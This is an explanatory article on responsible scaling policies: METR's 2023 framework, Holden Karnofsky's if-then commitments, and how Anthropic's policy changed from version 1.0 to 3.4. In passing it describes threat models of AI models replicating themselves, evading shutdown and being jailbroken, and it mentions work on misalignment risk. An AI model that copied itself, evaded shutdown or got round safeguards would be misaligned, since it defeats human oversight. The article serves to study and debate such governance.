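# METR and Holden Karnofsky on responsible scaling policies as flexible if-then commitments

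## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what did ARC Evals propose in 2023?

A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a document in which an AI company states what safeguards it would need if its models developed particular dangerous abilities, and what it will do if those safeguards are not ready in time. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was renamed METR in December 2023, developed the general idea. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted an RSP in September 2023. By February 2025, at least seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published comparable documents, which METR now calls "frontier AI safety policies".

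The company that adopts an RSP also writes it, runs most of the tests under it and can amend it, which raises the now practical question of whether the policy constrains the company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A company may pause because its policy requires it to or because its leaders think a pause is wise. The policy constrains the company only if it would make the company pause even when its leaders would rather continue.

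These documents often refer to capability evaluations and model weights. A capability evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do when testers try hard to draw them out, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it. Anthropic (2023) judged in version 1.0 of its policy that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. Someone who steals the weights can therefore get around most other safeguards, which is why RSPs devote so much space to computer security.

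### The people behind the idea

ARC Evals, now called METR, began inside the Alignment Research Center and announced on 19 September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation. A week later it published the founding text, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The post credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design", and credits Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who was METR's president by September 2026, with help on framing and language.

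Karnofsky links the general idea to Anthropic's own policy. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Harvard Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. In October 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had spent much of the past few months trying to get RSPs adopted. He left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, where he wrote a paper on the general form of such commitments. His post announcing the move, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, described his work as designing a framework of early warning signs with "precommitments" to have protections ready, or to pause development and deployment until they were.

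Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and that he joined full-time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main task. Anthropic confirmed the hiring to Mathews and Goldman (2025) for *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*. Karnofsky later led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy.

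Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and through her he has a financial interest in the company. When a reader of the Carnegie announcement pressed him on this, he answered that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the measures he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of the company's shares. Outsiders can't determine his motives, but the conflict affects how much weight to give his later recollections. In 2026 he wrote that he had always thought of the original policy as a "v1" that would be revised. He wrote this as an Anthropic employee defending a rewrite he had led, so the 2023 documents are better evidence of what the original proposals were.

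### The five components

METR defined an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or scaling them up. In METR's view, a good RSP has five components, which its post illustrates with two worked examples. One concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. METR feared that criminals or rogue states could turn such a model into an unusually flexible computer worm, which might grow to millions of copies and be impractical to shut down if it had even a few human helpers.

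- Limits are the specific observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or possibly unsafe. In the example, the observation is that a model can replicate and adapt on its own.
- Protections are the measures needed to contain the danger. For a self-replicating model METR wanted very good information security, so that neither an intruder nor the model itself could get the weights out.
- Evaluation means testing regularly enough to catch early warning signs before a model reaches the limit.
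- Response is what the developer does if a model passes the limit and protections cannot catch up quickly. METR mentioned restricting the model to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both.
- Accountability covers whether outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments, whether third parties can criticise them, and whether changes to the RSP happen in a rushed or opaque way.

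For the response component, METR asked whether the developer is "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved", which makes readiness to pause part of the standard for a good policy. In the replication example, a developer "might" commit to decisive action, which "could" mean a pause. The other example, about help with biological weapons, is stricter. A developer that cannot stop users from getting such help would need to withhold the model even from its own staff, and one that cannot secure the weights would need to avoid developing further models with the same ability until its security is good enough.

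In the worst cases METR considered, a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of such a model. Sufficient protection might then require advances in basic science whose timing nobody can predict, so METR said an RSP "might commit to an indefinite pause" that would last until the protections were good enough.

Whether a policy binds a developer depends as much on its accountability component as on its response component. METR assumed from the start that developers would change their RSPs, and asked only that they not do so hastily or in secret. In this list, it did not limit what changes they could make.

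### An offer to two camps

METR hoped that RSPs would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups disagree about a forecast, but they don't have to settle it to support an RSP, because the policy ties the decision to halt or continue development to test results. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon should expect the tests to find them and development to halt, while someone who thinks the fears are overblown should expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue.

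The argument depends heavily on the tests, and METR attached the proviso "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. In the discussion under *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum copy of the post, one commenter objected that a commitment conditional on risk covers, in practice, only the risks a company notices. Without fundamental breakthroughs, the commenter argued, evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. If that is right, the bargain favors the worried side less than it appears to, since development can continue after a clean result that doesn't show the model is safe.

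METR called the RSP a first step that safety-concerned companies could take themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It hoped that companies would gain practice by trying out tests and protections, that outsiders would compare and criticise the results, and that governments could later draw on working procedures and on people who had run them. METR expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published on 24 October 2023, Christiano likewise wrote that voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal or to have adequate oversight. He also wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

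METR added some of its plain language on this point in an edit on 26 October 2023. The forum copy preserves the earlier opening, in which METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes and "a pragmatic middle ground" between the two camps. Some readers worried that this made RSPs look like a good substitute for regulation, or made conditional pauses look like a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. The day before the edit, simeon_c (2023), a participant in AI standards work, published an objection titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He thought the name "responsible scaling policy" was misleading because it assumes that scaling will continue, and he proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He also wanted every RSP to open with a statement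 that it was voluntary, that nobody could show it to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

A month after publication, METR kept the name but added the sentences on the insufficiency of voluntary commitments and on regulation, with a footnote explaining why. It also softened a sentence about how far an RSP binds, from something close to an assurance to a statement of probability. In the original, adopting an RSP "should be" a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact" identify when scaling has become too dangerous and react appropriately. In the edited version, it "should ideally be" a signal about the developer's "likelihood" of doing so.

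### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published a template in its post, but Anthropic had already worked with the template's designers. Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework.

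The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that would probably stop attackers without a state behind them. It also promised not to deploy one unless expert testers had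 tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before first training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for METR's example of autonomous replication. A model would reach the ASL-3 warning line if it passed half of a set of tasks that take a human expert roughly two to eight hours each, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. One placeholder task was to build a simple worm that spreads through poorly secured machines. Anthropic set its warning lines below the capability level that worried it, by a margin it hoped was equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods). It committed to testing after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed the line at one test should still be below the dangerous level at the next.

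Anthropic wrote that following the scheme implies "that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline against which it measures risk, so it could not lower a model's level by arguing that a rival's model was just as dangerous. It reasoned that a danger from other companies' models does not make the same danger from its own acceptable.

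If a model crosses a warning line before the safeguards exist, Anthropic pauses training and analyses the risk. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until the company has defined that level and put that level's security measures in place. If Anthropic concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes new evaluations, amends the policy and continues. Some such provision is hard to avoid when the tests are as rough as these were, but it means Anthropic can legitimately end a pause by relying on its own judgement and amending its own policy.

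Anthropic has broad power to change the framework, which it said in the first paragraph "will evolve over time". The board of directors must approve changes after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, and Anthropic must publish them before they take effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, but it also foresaw "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case it would consult governments and make its reasons public as far as possible. This exception is narrower than the one for competitors that METR suggested a week later. However, Anthropic only predicted that most changes would be small, and no clause forbids a large one outside an emergency, provided that the board approves it and the company publishes it.

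Within weeks, Christiano singled out this part for improvement. He wrote that board approval ensures that someone decides deliberately and is "much better than nothing", but that effective independent oversight would be better. Version 1.0 stayed in force until October 2024. By July 2026, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed nine versions.

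## When does an if-then commitment require a pause, and when may a company go on?

In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky restated the idea behind RSPs in a more general form. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards need more time. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose one. Karnofsky explained the idea with a single worked example, which he invented rather than taking it from a company's policy, so that commercial and legal considerations would not affect it.

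### The trigger

The example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model crosses the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, if it can coach a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. As an illustration, his notes describe a novice who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. In the same illustration, a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

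Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) was more specific about damage. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He proposed six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for the automation of AI research. He also thought a tripwire was worth having only if the safeguards it required were hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. A well-chosen if-then commitment is therefore likely to be hard to keep.

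Developers can't directly observe whether a model has crossed this tripwire. They obviously can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists substitutes, from most to least expensive. Researchers could run laboratory studies in which participants attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They could also have a human expert play the model over a chat service, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest option, and the most common in 2024, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

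Answering such questions is much easier than guiding someone through the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close to it. For more capable models, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well even on those, he argued, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

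A developer can also leave a safety buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest a model is nearing the tripwire. The sixfold margin in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy was such a buffer. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This partly answers the objection that evaluations can never show a model to be safe, because a lack of evidence counted against the company. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.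 The weapons threshold referred to a model that could "significantly" help people with basic technical training, but it had no number like Karnofsky's 10 percent, and Anthropic treated its list of the specific capabilities as sensitive.

### The safeguards and the delay

In Karnofsky's example, a model that reaches the tripwire needs two safeguards. The developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it, and may store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A red team, perhaps from outside the company, tests the first safeguard by trying to get around it, and approves it only if the attempt fails. In 2024 nobody knew how to make models refuse harmful requests reliably without making them refuse nearly everything. Karnofsky saw no guarantee of a solution by any particular date, so a developer that had to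 wait for this safeguard could wait a long time.

A developer that can't provide the safeguards should "not deploy or even store" the model until it can. The ban on storage matters most here, because a company can't train a model without storing its weights. So Karnofsky wrote that the rule probably means pausing further development once warning signs show that the tripwire is close. He doesn't mention competitors when he first states the rule. That version describes a hard pause, in which a company must stop once a stated condition is met, whatever its rivals do.

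Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy added steps between the trigger and the halt. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the company would take these steps.

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but gave "the same level of assurance". They might block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network.
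2. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would impose stronger restrictions. For a deployment problem, it would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold instead. For a security problem, it would delete the weights.
3. Meanwhile it would not train models as capable as the one that needed the stronger security, or more so. If a model in training caught up, the company would pause training until the security standard was in place and it had established that the standard was sufficient for that model.

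Deleting the weights corresponds to Karnofsky's ban on storage, and is about as drastic a step as an AI company could promise. Anthropic said it was unlikely to need this step and expected to use the stronger restrictions rarely, because it thought interim measures would usually be available. Those measures were not supposed to lower the standard, but the same two officers decided whether a substitute was equivalent. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need approval from either. Anthropic also promised a roughly annual third-party review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

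Only a security failure could stop training under these steps. Anthropic stated in a footnote that it could continue training if it met the ASL-3 security standard, even if it did not meet the deployment standard. METR made the same distinction in its 2023 example about biological weapons. In both documents, the commitment to pause is narrower than a promise to stop building stronger models until every safeguard is ready.

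### How common such halts are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, found eight elements shared by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including conditions for halting development and deployment and provisions for updating the policy. The halting conditions differed in strength. OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below on a scale that ended at "critical". Google DeepMind would either put a model on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests.

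The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for updates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have both kinds of halting condition, and only Cohere has neither. This edition was the latest on METR's list of posts as of June 2026, but it describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

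The policies differ more than the counts suggest. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA is counted among the eight because it mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the quoted passage does not specify when that would be. xAI's conditions for deployment are scores on two benchmarks, and one condition is a dishonesty rate below 50%. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

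METR noted that the report is "descriptive, not prescriptive" and does not represent its recommendations. The finding that all twelve policies allow for updates is therefore evidence of what companies have written, not evidence that METR wanted the policies to be easy to change. Most of the policies contain a halting condition, but that does not show that any of these companies would halt.

### Exceptions for competition

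A well-known drawback of a hard pause is that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. Both METR and Karnofsky responded with an escape clause, which lets a company stop keeping a commitment under stated conditions. METR suggested one in 2023, though Karnofsky later had second thoughts about it. Karnofsky's own version is a single sentence in the Carnegie Endowment paper, and Anthropic had a third in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

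| | METR (2023) | Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others must be doing | Scaling in a way that creates unacceptably high risks | Not adhering to the commitments, and close to building more capable models | Passing a capability threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that they pose a serious risk to the world |
| What the company must try first | Every other way of preventing the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Nothing | Nothing |
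| What the company must admit | That it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe | Nothing | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own |
| What the company may do | Continue scaling, while working with governments to limit all developers | Stop adhering to the commitments | Lower its required safeguards, while making the case for regulation to the US government |
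| Who judges | The company | The company | The company |

To use METR's clause, a company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and accept responsibility for going ahead anyway. METR expected companies to prioritise safeguards partly to avoid having to do this. It also wrote that a policy with such a clause would still require rigorous testing, so the exception lifts the pause but not the policy's other requirements. In METR's sample wording, which Karnofsky reproduced in a note, the company would also seek the US government's input but would not need its permission.

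Karnofsky's condition is much easier to meet. A rival only has to be outside the commitments and close to building a more capable model, even if that model would be well short of any tripwire. The company is then free of "these commitments", presumably including the tests. A company behind the leaders would meet the condition as soon as one of them declined to make the same commitments. Karnofsky thought the situation was "hopefully not imminent", because the next generation of the most capable models would probably come from a small number of developers that had shown interest in if-then commitments. Their interest did not guarantee that they would adhere to such commitments.

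Karnofsky offered his sentence as a rough formula and referred readers to METR's wording for more detail. A company that adopted METR's wording would have to meet demanding conditions to use the exception, but one that copied his sentence could use it almost at will. Neither version would be a unilateral commitment, which a company keeps even if other developers make no similar one.

Anthropic's footnote is closer to METR's clause in how it treats danger, and closer to Karnofsky's in what it requires the company to do beforehand. Anthropic justifies it on the grounds that if someone else is already endangering the world, the additional risk from Anthropic "would be small". The company had rejected this kind of reasoning in version 1.0. Version 2.2 kept part of the older approach by still measuring the weapons threshold against the online resources of 2023. A rival's model therefore could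 not change whether Anthropic's model had crossed that threshold, though it could change what Anthropic had to do about it.

### The power to amend

Anthropic could also change the policy without pointing to a competitor, as long as the board approved the change and the company published it first, as in version 1.0. It had already changed the policy several times. In October 2024 it turned autonomous replication, METR's original example, from a trigger for stronger safeguards into a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first described required ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it thought dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels.

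California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes alongside the company policies, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may modify the framework, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

People who call an RSP "flexible" may mean any of three things, and they affect the company's obligations differently.

- A pause may depend on a trigger. The company owes nothing until a model reaches the threshold, and then owes the full pause. A conditional promise of this kind can be as strict as an unconditional one, provided the company does not control the finding that the condition is met.
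- A company may have an exception for competition. It can then go on although the threshold has been reached and the safeguards are missing, but only if certain things are true of its rivals. Outsiders can check at least some of those facts and can object if the company gets them wrong.
- A company may have the power to amend. No fact about models or rivals has to hold before it uses this power. It needs only the approvals that its own rules prescribe, and it can use them to remove a trigger or widen an exception.

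A demanding escape clause therefore constrains a company only as long as changing the policy is harder or more embarrassing than using the clause. METR required a company to declare its own scaling unsafe before using the clause, but not before rewriting the policy.

Karnofsky wanted companies to be able to revise their policies because the first ones were about a year old, and he expected that many of their tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping". Like METR, he thought companies would learn what was practical by trying it.

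That December, Karnofsky (2024) developed the argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared early commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from its users. Risk management in an industry such as nuclear power rests on long experience with a specific set of hazards. For AI, he argued, the most useful evidence may not exist until dangerous models do, and a mature science of the risks could take decades. Companies were building more capable models without waiting for that science, and if they waited for it before making commitments, they would probably make none. Governments would find it harder to start with rough rules and revise them, because every change to a law means a new political fight.

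Karnofsky advised critics to worry less about rigor and more about whether companies kept revising their policies and resolved the questions they had left open. By that test, frequent revisions are a good sign, but a reader would have to compare the versions to tell whether the policy had become stricter or looser.

These are reasons for a company to change its policy when it learns that a threshold was in the wrong place or that a quarterly test was too rushed to be useful. They don't justify dropping a pause that the company still believes the risk calls for. Karnofsky dealt with that situation separately, through the escape clause. In the Carnegie Endowment paper he wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, which is why he wanted regulation to follow.

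## What did the policy make Anthropic do, and what did version 3.0 change?

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models because it could no longer argue convincingly that they couldn't guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon. The policy then in force required stricter safeguards in that case, even though Anthropic had not found that the models could do this. This is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's conduct, because Anthropic took on a lot of work while the danger was still unproven.

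The main new protection against misuse was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", machine-learning filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material about such weapons. They guard against jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to give help it would normally refuse. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to fit them into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran them too. These teams had their own priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was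 worth the effort.

Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more for security, which he thinks was good. It also led the company to focus on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy out something as large as a model's weights. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected more ordinary security work. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant preventing even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

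Anthropic settled that question by narrowing the standard. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it declared the requirement met, so it is hard to separate the policy's effect on security from the change to the policy.

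Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed these lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

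Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an employee who helped run the policy. Hundreds of outsiders have attacked the classifiers through a "bug bounty" programme that pays for successful jailbreaks, but outsiders can't observe what Anthropic would have built without an RSP. Anthropic points out that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. This fits its claim to have set an example, but also the simpler explanation that any company with such a model would have wanted them.

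### Why Karnofsky wanted a rewrite

Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. His main complaint was about the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but he thought people generally took them to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. The research organisation RAND describes SL5, the top level on its security scale, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach this kind of protection in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

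He found that such a remote goal no longer motivated people to work. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would take effect late. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

He also thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake. Some competitors were close enough behind to treat it as an opportunity, and he expected the company to look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the politics of early 2026. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he had very little confidence that he could define that situation in advance.

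The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive to misjudge its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling out this ability was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

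This pressure arises because the company that makes the finding also bears the consequence. Anthropic could have reduced it by having an outside body make the finding while leaving the consequence in place. Karnofsky doubts that enough suitable bodies exist yet. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community, and they may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do these reviews.

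His remaining argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can no longer make a good case that risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic had been in this zone with biological weapons since May 2025. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, and slower studies had not settled the matter. In February 2026 Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial with results still to come. On the same day, Anthropic called the results of an extensive laboratory trial, presumably the same one, ambiguous. More powerful models are available before such studies end.

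The grey zone is a serious problem for the 2023 plan, in which a company that reached a threshold would use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. It is a weaker argument against precaution, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 while in the grey zone, and the old rule worked as intended in that case.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justified it mainly by the same collective action problem that was behind the escape clauses. It argued that a careful company that pauses alone would fall behind careless ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

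| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Company plans, plus recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, then a largely undefined ASL-4 | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses as models improve; anything stronger is a recommendation |
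| Automation of AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which required a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two, which calls for research projects, monitoring, testing and reports |
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then restrictions that could include a training pause | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

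The recommendations now include security against state-level thieves, roughly RAND's SL4, and the "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with less demanding ones and adds more if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

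In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to report whether it meets them. It may change them, but says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. This is the kind of ambitious but achievable target Karnofsky wanted, though Anthropic itself chose the target, measured the result and judged it a success.

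Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers models used only internally if they pose significant additional risks. If Anthropic considers the risk from AI across the industry high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must explain how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

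The reports can be substantial. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a series of separate claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through hidden or known misalignment. It also includes a section on how that argument might fail and Claude's review of the argument.

Version 3.0 made outside review of a report compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic withholds so much information that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The reviewer sees almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its findings, including any disagreement. Karnofsky thinks the bar for requiring review should ideally be somewhat lower, and says it is this high partly because of a lack of time.

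Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since a report admitting to high risk would draw less attention than a broken promise to pause. They still prefer the new policy because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This preference rests on their existing view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so someone who gave the old promise a fair chance of working would have more reason to regret losing it. Their other criticisms, which don't depend on that view, are that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

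### The remaining commitments to delay

Version 3.0 keeps only two commitments to delay, both in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to highly capable models, so they do not cover a model that is dangerous only because it can help make weapons.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
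- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell.

The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay.

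These conditions leave out the case that worried Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They also reverse the burden of proof, since missing evidence about a model counted against Anthropic under version 2.2, but under version 3.0 Anthropic owes no delay when it lacks evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often have too little information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky's reason for this design is that a promise to pause unless rivals could show good behaviour might force a damaging halt that nobody thought useful. He sees the appendix mainly as a way to signal intentions, with little upside or downside.

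### From version 3.1 to November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and gave it approval over the reviewers, which made Anthropic's reporting somewhat less dependent on its executives. Version 3.3 redefined the higher weapons threshold as the ability to replace scarce world-class experts. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, entitles at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff, to a fully unredacted Risk Report.

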